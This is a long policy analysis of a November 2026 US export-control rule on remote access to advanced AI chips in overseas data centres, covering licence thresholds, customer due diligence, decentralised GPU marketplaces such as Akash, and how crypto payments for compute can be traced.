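The type of chip can determine whether a rental needs a licence. If the Singapore company rents 500 H100s, their aggregate TPP is about 7.9 million, or two thirds of the threshold. If it rents 500 B200s, the total is 18 million, which is above the threshold. The clusters in the best-known offshore deals are far larger. ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s come to about 1.3 billion, more than a hundred times the threshold.

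The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. Data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator with 200 B200s for a Chinese customer in Johor and another 200 in Jakarta would be below the threshold at each site, but above it if the two sites were linked. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to assess whether BIS might count them together, and whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

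Adding up only connected chips makes sense because a large training job needs a fast network between them. But ordinary clouds already balance work between sites and keep copies of data in several places, so most of a large operator's region could count as one data centre.

BIS is less clear about how to add up customers. It refers in one passage to access for "an entity" headquartered in a restricted country and in another to compute for "companies". Suppose that ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 100 B200s from the same data centre. Each firm has 3.6 million TPP, so none needs a licence if they are counted separately, but their combined 36 million is three times the threshold. A cautious operator would add them up, since the rule concerns the data centre's use. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the aggregation method as the main points on which companies should consider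 commenting.

### What suppliers have to find out

"Knowledge" has its usual broad meaning in export law, and the test applies at the time of the transaction. If the operator finds a Chinese customer two years later, the operator becomes liable, but a server builder that made honest enquiries does not.

Some earlier deals show what this would mean. Indosat ordered its racks after securing INF Tech as a customer, so it would have known from the start that the chips were for a Chinese company. The builder, Aivres, would have needed a licence too if it had known this. Datasection would not name its customer in public, so a careful supplier would have had to ask who it was.

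BIS requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must check whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. Another part of the rule places the same duty on foreign chip factories. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) describes the due diligence duty as a requirement for overseas data centres to identify their end users.

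An operator has to trace each large customer to its ultimate parent, establish where that parent is headquartered, and total the TPP it provides to customers with a restricted parent. It can calculate the total from its own records, since it allocates the machines. Tracing the parent is similar to a bank's check on company owners, but a list of individual owners would not be enough, because the operator needs to know where the company at the top is headquartered.

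Resellers make compliance harder because the rule covers indirect access. An operator that provides 1,000 B200s to a reseller has to find out who the reseller's customers are. The operator may be satisfied with the reseller's promise that none of them is Chinese, but BIS may later ask whether there were signs that the promise was false. Payment details could be one such sign. If a Singapore reseller's deposits came from a company in Shenzhen, it would be hard to argue that the reseller had only local customers.

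These checks go further than the 2024 proposal on cloud customer identification in that they apply to a Malaysian operator that owns its machines. They are also narrower, because a customer that rents a single server risks crossing the threshold only if it is one of many such customers.

### Recommendation systems and other exceptions

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a shop or social network shows each user. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same national security threat as advanced AI models. The exception could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose app TikTok depends on such a system, and to Alibaba's online shops.

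The same GPUs can train a recommendation system in the morning and a language model in the afternoon, and the bill would look the same for either. To rely on the exception, an operator needs to know what its customer is running, which cloud companies generally say they do not monitor. The operator could ask the customer for a written assurance, or dedicate certain machines to recommendation work and check how the customer uses them.

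The rule has no comparable general exception for other commercial work. BIS was concerned about running advanced models as well as training them, so a Chinese company that serves chatbot users in Europe from a cluster in Malaysia would count towards the threshold. A Chinese company that uses a large cluster for film effects would apparently count too.

BIS reviews applications case by case, whereas it normally refuses applications to ship the most powerful chips to China. A Chinese company that could not get B200s delivered to Shanghai might therefore still get access to B200s in Malaysia, if BIS approves the operator's application. The effect of the rule will depend heavily on how often BIS approves applications and what conditions it sets. It could, for example, approve a fixed number of GPUs and require regular reports on their use.

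### Services that already exist

Data centres that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. If they do not, they "face future export restrictions". These restrictions are a serious threat to an operator that wants to keep buying NVIDIA chips, but less so to one that has finished building and needs no more hardware.

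The deadline falls well before the end of many contracts, including Apex's main agreement with Megaspeed. A licence for that agreement is very unlikely because both companies are now on the Entity List. Other operators may try to reduce a Chinese customer's share to below 12 million TPP or replace that customer. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day grace period, subject to conditions.

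BIS also makes claims about whether data centres that Chinese companies used remotely before November 2026 were lawful. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". BIS presents the rule as a logical extension of the existing licence requirement for chips destined for Chinese-owned companies. If an operator used a Chinese renter's deposit to buy chips specifically for that renter, an official could argue that the chips were always destined for the renter and had needed a licence since 2023.

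The operator has a strong reply. BIS had held since 2009 that providing compute was not an export, and it had generally not attached conditions on remote use to export licences. NVIDIA and several lawyers publicly described offshore rentals as lawful, and BIS apparently did not contradict them. BIS would therefore find it hard to punish a company for an ordinary rental at market prices, which its own published opinions appeared to allow. The operator's case would be weaker if the renter had paid for nearly all the hardware and controlled what happened to it, as may have happened with Apex.

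### The five additional countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. This requirement applies regardless of who uses the chips, so a supplier needs a licence for its next delivery even to a Malaysian operator with only Malaysian customers. The Commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

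Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt from this country-based requirement. Morrison Foerster notes that the exemption depends on reports from the supplier. These reports are due monthly (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Microsoft could therefore keep equipping its own data centre in Malaysia without a country licence, but the data-centre requirement would still apply if it gave a Chinese customer more than 12 million TPP there.

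One of the two requirements applies to data centres anywhere if the customer or its parent has its headquarters in a country under an arms embargo. Some coverage confused it with the other requirement. Johnson, for example, describes the new restrictions as applying to data centres in embargoed countries. Datasection would need a licence to keep providing 5,000 B200s to Tencent from its site in Osaka, which is in neither an embargoed country nor one of the additional five. Its planned cluster in Bangkok would come under both requirements.

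The rule also puts pressure on governments. Commerce says that it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion, and that it may restrict imports from them, require more licences for chips or lower their standing in the export-control system. This could matter because Singapore, for one, does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls.

### Rentals inside the United States

The rule probably does not cover a Chinese company that rents GPUs in Oregon, because BIS's summary refers to "overseas data centers" and its statement of purpose to "foreign data centers". There is some doubt because the description of the licence requirement covers data centres "wherever located".

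The acts that require a licence are a better guide to the rule's reach. Selling chips to an American company for use in Oregon is not an export, and neither is moving them from Oregon to Texas. The export regulations define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country, so a change of use in Oregon does not qualify. The phrase "wherever located" most likely means that the rule covers data centres in Japan and Norway as well as Malaysia.

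If this reading is right, a Chinese company can still rent 10,000 B200s in the United States without anyone needing a licence, unless another restriction applies, such as sanctions or military-use rules. The cloud company also has no general duty to find out who owns the customer, because Commerce never finished the 2024 proposal. A network that spans the border would be more complicated, because access to the American part might count towards the total for chips that an operator wants to install abroad.

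BIS may find domestic rentals less worrying because it can inspect American data centres and courts can order their operators to hand over records. But a model is just as useful to its owner whether it was trained in Oregon or Johor.

The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683), introduced by New York congressman Michael Lawler, would remove this limit. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), it would let BIS control foreign persons' use, through the internet or a cloud service, of any item under its rules. BIS would then no longer need to identify an export or a change of use abroad. A version of the bill passed the House in 2024 as part of a larger package on China but stalled in the Senate, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

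### The argument over controlling rentals

Supporters of the rule point out that a company that trains a model on rented GPUs keeps the model when the rental ends, and can download it to China. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the KYC proposal for compute providers, argued in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that an AI chip, unlike a missile, can be useful to someone who doesn't possess it, so a company that is denied chips can connect remotely to a data centre in Malaysia. Lawler told Congress that remote access gave China a real way to get around the controls. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as an important step.

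The best evidence on this side is Tan's judgement that ByteDance and Alibaba seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on NVIDIA chips in Southeast Asia. If so, years of restrictions on shipments to China had much less effect on those two companies than one would infer from the shipment figures. Feith, in *AI and the American Dream*, argues more broadly for strict controls, telling a Senate committee that they are important for preserving America's technological, economic and security advantages. That argument depends on chips being scarce enough in China that losing access abroad would slow its developers.

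Opponents point to the customers that American companies would lose. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, concedes in *AI Export Controls* that bills such as the Remote Access Security Act would probably restrict what adversaries can develop, but expects them to limit innovation in the United States as well. NVIDIA and the cloud companies fund new products partly with revenue that depends on rentals to Chinese customers. The Carnegie Endowment reports that industry groups and foreign governments also object to giving BIS such sweeping power over a cross-border service.

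The leverage argument is that while Chinese developers rent American chips, the provider can cut them off and the United States can learn something about what they are doing. If they move to Chinese chips, both advantages disappear, and Chinese chipmakers gain revenue and engineering experience. The United States has tried to discourage that move. On the day it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS warned that using certain Huawei AI chips could violate US export controls, but a Chinese company working in China has little reason to heed that warning.

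The strength of this argument depends on how soon Chinese chipmakers can supply enough good chips. If they cannot for several years, Chinese developers who lose access to offshore clusters will mostly have less compute. If they can do so sooner, the rule will speed up a switch to domestic chips that was coming anyway. China also has its own reasons to promote domestic chips, so it would probably keep trying even if its developers could still rent American ones. The leverage argument also assumes that the United States would be willing to cut renters off, which it had hardly done before November 2026.

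American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes cloud controls as part of a wider expansion, from chips to chipmaking equipment and then, in 2026, to foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. It urges policymakers to consider whether the controls work before extending them further. The same question applies to this rule, particularly to its threshold and BIS's ability to enforce it.

### Is 12 million the right number?

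One objection is that the threshold is low for a measure aimed at the most advanced models. The 32,768-GPU cluster in NVIDIA's speed projection has about a hundred times as many chips as the smallest B200 cluster over the threshold. A data centre with 333 B200s, just under the limit, would need more than four years at full 16-bit speed to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce suggested as a reporting threshold. Because the limit is fixed, it will cover smaller clusters as chips get faster. A customer can already use fewer than half as many B200s as H100s while staying under it.

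On the other hand, a company does not need 10²⁶ operations to build a useful model, and small clusters can run or adapt models that others have trained. A lower limit also leaves a margin for customers that rent from several unconnected operators, each of which sees only part of the total. A more basic weakness is that TPP does not account for the length of a rental, so 300 B200s rented for a year stay under the threshold while 400 rented for a day exceed it, despite performing far less computation. A rule that also counted total operations would handle these cases better, but operators would have to track each customer's use over time.

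### Who will enforce it

The data centres are abroad and their customer lists are private, so BIS will rely mostly on operators to check their own compliance and apply for licences. Its record with Megaspeed does not suggest that it will catch violations quickly. Commerce began investigating the company in 2024, and Singapore's police helped Commerce agents check Megaspeed's sites in 2025, but BIS did not add it to the Entity List until November 2026.

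Politics explains some of the delay. In the week before BIS issued the rule, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict NVIDIA's exports to Megaspeed, ABC News reports. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. A lack of staff would not explain why BIS so suddenly stopped adding to the Entity List. It added 143 companies and other parties between March and October 2025, then none in the first half of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026).

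The drafting of the rule may also cause trouble, because BIS must administer a text that it attributes to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS has to answer operators' questions about linked data centres and recommendation systems, and decide their licence applications before the February deadline.

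## How decentralised GPU marketplaces take orders and payment

The November 2026 rule relies on data-centre operators to identify their customers. On a decentralised GPU marketplace, an operator may know a customer only as an account address. On these networks, independent machine owners rent out GPUs, and a blockchain handles the orders and payments. The owner can be a data-centre company or someone with a gaming computer at home.

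Akash began as a market for ordinary processors and added GPUs as demand for AI grew. Its public documentation describes in detail how a rental works, from the first order to the final refund.

### One rental on Akash

Suppose the Singapore company with the Shanghai parent needs one H100 for ten hours, and a provider on Akash will rent one out for $3 an hour.

The company first needs credit in ACT, a token worth about one dollar of compute. To get ACT, it gives up (or "burns", in Akash's term) AKT, the network's tradable token. The company can spend ACT on rentals or convert it back into AKT, but cannot sell it or send it to others. Before this system started in March 2026, renters could also pay in USDC, a stablecoin (a crypto token whose issuer holds its value at one dollar). Akash Network's *Burn Mint Equilibrium On Akash* explains that those payments had weakened demand for AKT.

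The company then writes a file describing the software it wants to run, the hardware it needs, the most it will pay and any conditions, such as the machine's location. It submits the order with a deposit of at least 5 ACT, according to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*. The order stays open for about five minutes.

Providers run software that watches for new orders and bids on them automatically, usually within two minutes. They put down a deposit with each bid and get it back when the bid closes. Akash Network's *How does the Marketplace work?* gives performance and security as reasons for requiring the deposit.

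Bids are priced per block, a batch of transactions that the network adds to its ledger about every six seconds. At 600 blocks an hour, the $3 hourly price is 0.005 ACT per block. When the company accepts a bid, the blockchain records a lease that fixes the price and reserves the machine.

The company then sends a "manifest", the full instructions for running its software, directly to the provider over an encrypted connection. The manifest can include private settings and the passwords needed to download the software. The software normally starts within a minute.

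The deposit stays in escrow, an account controlled by the network's software, so neither party can just take the money. The provider earns 0.005 ACT with every block. Transferring tokens each time would be too slow, so the network calculates what the provider has earned, and the provider can withdraw that sum at any time, according to an older Akash Network guide. The ledger may therefore show only a few withdrawals for a rental that lasts weeks.

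After ten hours, or 6,000 blocks, the company owes 30 ACT. If it deposited 50 ACT and now closes the lease, it gets 20 back. Payment comes out of the deposit, so the provider never has to send a bill or collect a debt. If the deposit had run out earlier, the lease would have ended and the software would have stopped.

Akash was originally designed to pay providers in AKT. Providers now receive ACT, which they can convert to AKT at the market price, according to Javed in *Akash Network*, the network's report on early 2026.

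### What the ledger shows

| Step | On the public ledger | Kept off the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Buying credit | Address supplying the AKT, address receiving the ACT, amounts | Names of the people or companies behind the addresses |
| Order | Renter's address, hardware requested, maximum price, deposit | Reason for the rental |
| Bids | Providers' addresses and prices | Providers' legal names, unless they publish them |
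| Lease | Both addresses, agreed price, status | Any separate contract between the parties |
| Manifest | After an update, a digital fingerprint of the new order file | Settings and passwords |
| Running and closing | Withdrawals, refund, final status | The renter's data, logs and results |

A bank usually knows who holds the paying account but not which chips the payment covers. On Akash, anyone can look up a lease and see what hardware the renter ordered, the price and how long the lease lasted. If the order specifies the GPU model, an observer can calculate the TPP and use the length of the lease to estimate the maximum number of operations. But the ledger does not show that the renter is a Singapore company or that its parent is in Shanghai.

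The hardware details are also only as reliable as the provider, because providers publish their own location and GPU models, as Akash Network's *Providers & Leases* describes. Some providers carry an "audited" label, and renters can accept bids only from them. However, anyone on the network can assign audited attributes, so renters have to judge the label by the auditor's reputation.

The address that pays may belong to someone other than the user. The message that creates ACT has separate fields for the payer and the account receiving the credit. Several parties can also fund one rental, for instance when a grant programme pays for a developer's GPUs. An investigator who identifies the payer may therefore still not know who used the GPUs, as with a bank transfer from a subsidiary.

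Renters on Akash can pay without handling crypto. On the Console, Akash's website for renters, they can sign in with a GitHub or Google account and pay by card. The Console then buys AKT for them and converts it to ACT. Akash's design includes an optional memo field on that conversion, which could hold a card receipt number, linking the public ledger entry to a specific card payment.

Even without the memo, the Console needs some record of which customer paid for which credit. If the renter uses a self-hosted wallet (a crypto account that the user controls directly), there may be no card or Console account to examine, so the investigator has to start with where the renter got the AKT.

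### Render, io.net and the company-run marketplaces

Render began with computer graphics for film and other media and has since moved into AI. According to Crypto AI Tracker, it has used its own version of a burn-and-mint token system since 2023. Customers' payments destroy tokens, and the network creates new ones to reward machine operators. No token passes from the customer to the operator, so anyone tracing the tokens would also need the job records to connect the two, whereas a lease on Akash lists both addresses.

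io.net combines its own marketplace with GPUs from other networks, including Render, Filecoin and Aethir. Carpinito, in *Decentralized Compute Networks*, a 2025 report that io.net funded, calls this an aggregation layer. The customer orders in one place, and the work can run on another network's machines. This makes io.net much like a reseller, and a machine owner may not be able to tell whose work it is running.

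Vast.ai and RunPod also rent out machines that belong to other people, but each marketplace is run by a company that holds the customer's account, takes card payments and pays the machine owners. A single company so has records of the customer, the payment, the machine and the hours rented, much as an ordinary cloud company does.

Renting on Akash with a self-hosted wallet comes closest to having no central party. Renting through the Akash Console is somewhat more like using an ordinary cloud service, although the GPU may be the same. Render and io.net also have identifiable organisations behind them. Carpinito describes the graphics company OTOY as Render's parent, and io.net became compliant with SOC 2, a security auditing standard, in April 2025. Vast.ai and RunPod are the most like ordinary clouds.

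### What the terms of service ask

Overclock Labs, which created Akash, also runs Homenode, a service that lets people rent out their home gaming GPUs. Overclock Labs' *Terms of Service* (2026) require machine owners to provide a name, an email address, a password and a wallet address to open an account, but do not list an identity document.

The owner must declare that they are not a citizen of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria or certain occupied regions of Ukraine, and are not using the service from any of those places. The terms also exclude other places under Treasury sanctions and people on OFAC's main sanctions list, but do not name China.

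RunPod similarly requires renters to confirm that they comply with US sanctions and export controls, when they open an account and for as long as they use it, according to ConductAtlas, a website that summarises companies' terms. RunPod excludes anyone in an embargoed country and anyone controlled by, or acting for, an entity there. It can close the account of a customer who makes a false declaration. OctaSpace, a smaller network, binds machine owners and renters to the same *Terms & Conditions*.

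The Singapore company could probably make most of these declarations truthfully, since neither it nor its parent is under sanctions. RunPod's wording is less clear. An "embargoed" country usually means one under a broad US trade embargo, such as Cuba, but it could also mean one in Country Group D:5, such as China. Under the second meaning, the Shanghai parent's control would be enough to exclude the company.

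In either case, RunPod learns about the parent only if the customer is honest or someone checks. A declaration mainly helps afterwards, by giving RunPod a clear reason to close the account.

Since September 2025, Akash has required new users who want $100 of free credit to enter a card, which it does not charge. Javed, in *Akash*, the network's review of 2025, says the purpose is to filter out people with little intention of becoming customers. The card gives investigators a lead, although Akash did not introduce the requirement to verify identities.

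### How big the marketplaces are

The decentralised compute sector had on-chain revenue of about $80 million a year in mid-2026, according to Blockworks Research's *Financializing the AI Supply Chain*. The networks' tokens were worth about $7.5 billion, roughly 94 times that revenue, so token prices are a poor guide to how much compute the networks provide.

Revenue gives a rough idea of the number of GPUs in use. An H100 on a one-year contract cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. At that price, $80 million would pay for about 3,900 H100s running all year. Excluding the sector's revenue from graphics work, storage and ordinary processors would lower the estimate. If the GPUs were cheaper models, the same revenue would pay for more of them, but not necessarily for more computing power. The revenue figure omits payments that never reach a blockchain,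 including most card payments to company-run marketplaces.

The estimate is about 62 million TPP, less than the 83 million of INF Tech's single cluster in Jakarta. The next table also gives the comparison in dollars, using $3 per GPU-hour for the ByteDance cluster.

| | GPUs | Revenue or rent per year |
|---|---|---|
| Akash, at its early 2026 rate | 84 in use | $1 million |
| Decentralised compute sector, mid-2026 | Equivalent of about 3,900 H100s | $80 million |
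| Datasection's Osaka contract | 5,000 B200s | $135 million |
| ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s | About $950 million |

Akash had 58 providers and an average of 84 GPUs in use in the first quarter of 2026, and it generated $257,580 in fees, nearly all from leases. These figures come from Messari, a crypto research firm, and are reported in TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*. Even if all 84 GPUs had been H100s, their combined TPP would have been 1.3 million, about a ninth of the threshold in the November rule.

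Akash's own account of 2025 is much more favourable. Javed reports more than 1,000 GPUs, average utilisation of 60% and $3.15 million in spending, up from $1.38 million in 2024. That spending would have paid for only about 150 H100s running around the clock for a year at $2.35 an hour, so either many of the GPUs were much cheaper models or fewer were in use than reported.

Business also seems to have fallen sharply after the summer. BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain services company, reports lease income of $851,700 for the third quarter of 2025, more than three times Messari's total for early 2026. It also reports utilisation above 80% at the start of 2026. This is hard to reconcile with Messari's figure of 84 GPUs, since Crypto AI Tracker reports a capacity of 587 GPUs for the last quarter of 2025 and a 46% fall in utilisation that quarter.

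Around May 2026, AMBCrypto found 217 GPUs available on an Akash dashboard.

The $5 million in Javed's report on early 2026 is the total customers have ever spent on Akash's compute, not one quarter's revenue. Akash customers created 3.1 million deployments in 2025, up 466%, but only 126,025 new leases, up 2%. The rest of the growth in deployments came from orders that never became rentals. The shift Javed sees towards short AI jobs doesn't explain this gap, because short jobs also need leases. The average lease brought in $25.

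None of these counts shows how many data-centre GPUs a renter could get. For *Akash Network*, a SemiAnalysis review, Nanos, Nishball and Patel tried to rent an H200, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, but could get neither that nor an H100. They then requested an RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, and gave up after a few hours without a bid. They concluded that Akash was "basically not ready for any workloads". This was one attempt on an unknown date, and Akash customers do rent GPUs, but it is the most direct evidence on availability.

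io.net has claimed a far larger supply, more than 300,000 verified GPUs. If customers had rented all of them at just 10 cents an hour, they would have spent about $263 million a year, over three times the on-chain revenue of the whole sector. Most of these GPUs were therefore probably idle, unless io.net earns a great deal that does not appear on a blockchain.

Low prices are supposed to be the main attraction of decentralised marketplaces. Carpinito put an H100 at about $2 an hour on decentralised networks in 2025, compared with around $12 on Amazon's cloud. But a one-year contract elsewhere cost as little as $1.70 an hour that October, according to SemiAnalysis. A customer that needs thousands of GPUs would compare contract prices and also want a fast network between the machines.

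### Who would owe a legal duty

If Akash matched a machine owner in Malaysia with a renter that turned out to be a Chinese company, export officials could consider the machine owner, the company behind the website, the software developers and the token holders.

The machine owner is the most obvious candidate under the November rule, since it controls the machine and decides whether to rent it out. But an owner with a few dozen GPUs is far below 12 million TPP, so the data-centre requirement would not apply. An owner with thousands of H100s would have a duty to investigate its customers and would struggle to explain why its software accepted orders from unknown addresses.

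Sanctions have no such threshold, but an American renting out a single gaming GPU is unlikely to recognise from a ledger address that the renter is on OFAC's list. Overclock Labs' terms make Homenode owners "solely responsible" for complying with the law. Such a clause can settle whether Overclock Labs or the owner bears the cost, but it does not remove the company's own legal duties.

A company that takes the renter's card and manages the account is much better placed to check the customer. If it is American, it has to follow US sanctions law. Its duty under the export rule is less certain, because it may never own or move a chip. The case for a duty is stronger if the company also assigns the machines, as a company-run marketplace may do, because BIS could argue that the company is the one changing their use. General Prohibition 10 could also apply if the company knowingly services chips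 involved in a violation.

The 2024 proposal on cloud customers set no minimum size for providers, so someone in Ohio renting out one gaming GPU might have needed a customer identification programme. If a company ran the marketplace's website, the GPU's owner could perhaps have relied on that company's checks.

Developers who only publish the software have no customers and no chips, so they are less likely to owe either duty. Some developers do more than publish, however. When a spam attack hit Akash in March 2025, its core team worked with the validators, the operators who check and record transactions, to change transaction costs within hours. A regulator would probably take an interest in anyone who can do that, even if the ability to intervene does not by itself create a duty to intervene.

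Token holders have the final say on important changes. Between 26 October and 2 November 2026, they voted on moving the AKT token from Akash's own blockchain to Solana, a larger one, with 97.3% in favour (Daodu, 2026, *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain*). Moving the marketplace will need a separate vote. The holders could presumably also vote for identity checks. But voting on the network's rules does not make them subject to a licence requirement, which applies to someone who exports or transfers a chip.

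If the marketplace does move, Solana's validators will replace Akash's roughly 100 validators in recording its leases, alongside transactions unrelated to compute. Officials would then have one fewer group working specifically on Akash that they could ask to intervene.

### Whether the machines are linked data centres

The November rule combines the compute of separate data centres only if a network joins them into a unified whole. A shared blockchain for orders and payments probably does not meet that test. Each Akash lease is with a single provider, and a renter who wants to move to another must close the deployment and create a new one. A renter can use several providers at once, but must supply the system that divides the work between them and keeps the data consistent.

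Some services built on Akash look more like a unified whole. Homenode groups home GPUs into regional clusters, and under Overclock Labs' terms, several independent providers may process a user's requests. Those machines share work, but BIS's definition also requires data replication, which the terms do not describe. BIS may also have to decide whether a home with a gaming computer counts as a data centre.

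Akash is currently too small for the answer to matter in practice. Even if all 217 GPUs available in May had been H100s and a Chinese company had rented every one, their combined TPP would have been 3.4 million.

io.net lets customers deploy clusters and can route work to other networks. If the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated machines on those networks as linked, somebody would have to add up the total processing performance (TPP) that Chinese companies rent across all of them. Individual machine owners cannot do this because they see only their own share. io.net could do it for orders placed through its own service, but only if it knew which customers had Chinese parent companies.

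## Following crypto payments for compute

Anyone can look up a lease on Akash and see the hardware, the price and both account addresses. Identifying who is behind an address takes blockchain analysts, who work at law-enforcement agencies, crypto exchanges and specialist firms such as Chainalysis. Their methods work well only for some tasks, and most of the published evidence on them comes from criminal cases involving Bitcoin.

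### From an address to a name

An analyst usually starts by working out which addresses have the same owner. A Bitcoin user's coins are normally spread over many addresses. Suppose a user has 0.3 bitcoin at one address and 0.4 at another, and wants to pay someone 0.6. The user's wallet software spends both amounts in one transaction, sends 0.6 to the payee and returns the remaining 0.1, less a fee, to a new address that the user controls.

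Spending from both addresses requires both private keys, so the analyst assumes that one person controls them, a rule called the co-spending heuristic. The analyst can also assume that the change went back to the payer, which adds the address that received it to the group. According to *Extending Blockchain Untraceability with Plausible Deniability* (2026), researchers introduced both rules in 2013. By applying them repeatedly, an analyst can build a cluster of many thousands of addresses.

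The change rule is the riskier of the two because the analyst must guess which part of the transaction was the change. In *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, Möser and Narayanan (2021) collected transactions whose change was already known and used them to predict change more accurately. They also looked for ways to prevent cluster collapse, in which a few wrong links merge the addresses of unrelated people into one huge cluster.

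A cluster stays anonymous until someone links it to outside information. Chainalysis does this with leaked data, court documents and information from exchanges, according to Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024). An investigator can also send a small payment to a service and note which address receives it.

The analyst then follows the money from cluster to cluster until it reaches an exchange, where customers turn ordinary money into crypto (an on-ramp) or crypto back into ordinary money (an off-ramp). *Increasing the Efficiency of Cryptoasset Investigations by Connecting the Cases* (2023) applied the method to fraud, using co-spending analysis to find 69 clusters with 1,563 addresses linked to fake trading schemes and 147 clusters with 968 addresses linked to sextortion emails. If money from such a cluster reaches an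 exchange that checks its customers' identities, the police can ask the exchange for the account holder's name.

### How often the labels are right

Only the owners of the addresses know for certain whether a cluster is correct, so independent tests are rare. One of the best is *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025), which compared Chainalysis's labels with the records of BestMixer, Hansa Market and Wall Street Market, three criminal services that police had seized. Fewer than 0.5% of the labels were false positives, but overall accuracy ranged from 24.54% to 94.85%.

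Labels were therefore almost always right, but many addresses had none, so an investigator can trust a match more than the lack of one. Coverage also changed over time, and when the researchers added a second tracing company, they found it difficult to generalise from the results.

The figures from the trial of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the mixing service Bitcoin Fog, look much better. The government's experts used Chainalysis software to link more than 900,000 addresses to the service. To defend the software, prosecutors cited a cooperating defendant's review of clustered addresses, which found 99.9146% correct, or about one error in 1,200. That error rate counts only addresses wrongly included in the clusters, not those the software missed. A Chainalysis witness said the software tends to include too few addresses, which fits the Delft results.

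Chainalysis had not compiled an error rate for its software. The judge admitted the evidence anyway, partly because investigators regularly check the software's labels against records they subpoena from exchanges. The prosecution also had other evidence, such as forum posts. Fortune (2024) reported that an investigator from the tracing company CipherTrace, appearing for the defence, called the attributions "unverifiable" and pointed out that no standards body oversees such companies. CipherTrace competes with Chainalysis, but the complaint about oversight is fair.

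A jury convicted Sterlingov in March 2024. The federal appeals court in Washington later upheld the conviction and found the forensic evidence linking him to Bitcoin Fog reliable enough, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. Much of the argument on appeal concerned the FBI's analysis of internet addresses, so the ruling adds little support for the reliability of clustering.

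If several Bitcoin users combine their payments in one transaction, the co-spending rule wrongly treats them as one person. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) warns of this and notes that a sudden merger of two large clusters can indicate a mistake. False links probably caused some enormous "superclusters" on another blockchain, Cardano, according to *Heuristic-Based Address Clustering in Cardano Blockchain* (2025).

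Labels also arrive late. Chainalysis first estimated that illicit addresses received $24.2 billion in 2023. A year later, *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the estimate to $46.1 billion, largely because Chainalysis had identified more of the addresses. A renter's address that passed a compute provider's screening in 2023 could have been flagged the following year.

None of these tests involved compute payments, and the Bitcoin results carry over only in part. Akash, Ethereum and Solana use accounts with a running balance, much like bank accounts. An ordinary payment comes from a single account and leaves no change, so the two Bitcoin rules rarely apply. Ethereum tracing has no standard rule to replace them, and analysts mostly follow the visible transfers from one account to the next. That works well for a single payment, but it is harder to show that ten accounts renting GPUs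 belong to the same company.

### Tracing one compute lease

Suppose the Singapore company with the Shanghai parent buys $1,000 of AKT, Akash's token, on an exchange and moves it to a self-hosted wallet. It then converts some of the AKT into compute credit and rents an H100 for ten hours at $3 an hour.

| Step | On the public ledger | Who can supply a name |
|---|---|---|
| The company pays the exchange by bank transfer | Nothing | The bank and the exchange |
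| The exchange sends AKT to the company's wallet | Amount, time, both addresses | The exchange |
| The company buys credit and rents the GPU | Hardware, price, length of lease, both addresses | Nobody, unless a party has published its address |
| The provider sends its earnings to an exchange | Amount, time, both addresses | The provider's exchange |
| The provider withdraws dollars to its bank | Nothing | The exchange and the bank |

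An investigator can trace the AKT tokens from the lease back to the exchange in a few steps. The exchange pools its customers' tokens, so the ledger shows only that the payment came from the exchange. But the exchange's own records show which customer asked it to send that amount to that address. If the renter paid by card through Akash's website, the trail leads to the website's operator instead.

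Once the exchange has supplied the name, the investigator can see every lease that the address has paid for. To learn as much from bank transfers, the investigator would have to ask the bank and each provider. Officials can also search the ledger before they suspect anyone, for example by listing all leases above a certain number of GPUs. They could not search an ordinary cloud company's customer accounts that way.

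The exchange supplies the Singapore company's name. As with a bank transfer, that name may not lead to the Shanghai parent or, if a reseller bought the AKT, to the real user.

### Where the trail breaks

Payments through a self-hosted wallet are visible, but no company holds a customer file for the wallet. If tokens pass through several such wallets, an analyst can see each transfer without knowing whether the tokens were sold to a stranger or moved between one company's own wallets.

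A mixer pools deposits from many users and pays them out to new addresses, so the ledger no longer shows which deposit funded which withdrawal. Investigators can still use timing and amounts to estimate the likely matches, especially when few people are using the mixer, but they can't confirm a match this way.

To follow a payment from one blockchain to another, an analyst has to match entries on two ledgers. This is fairly easy when the transfer service publishes both sides of the transaction. Otherwise, the analyst needs the service's records or has to compare amounts and times.

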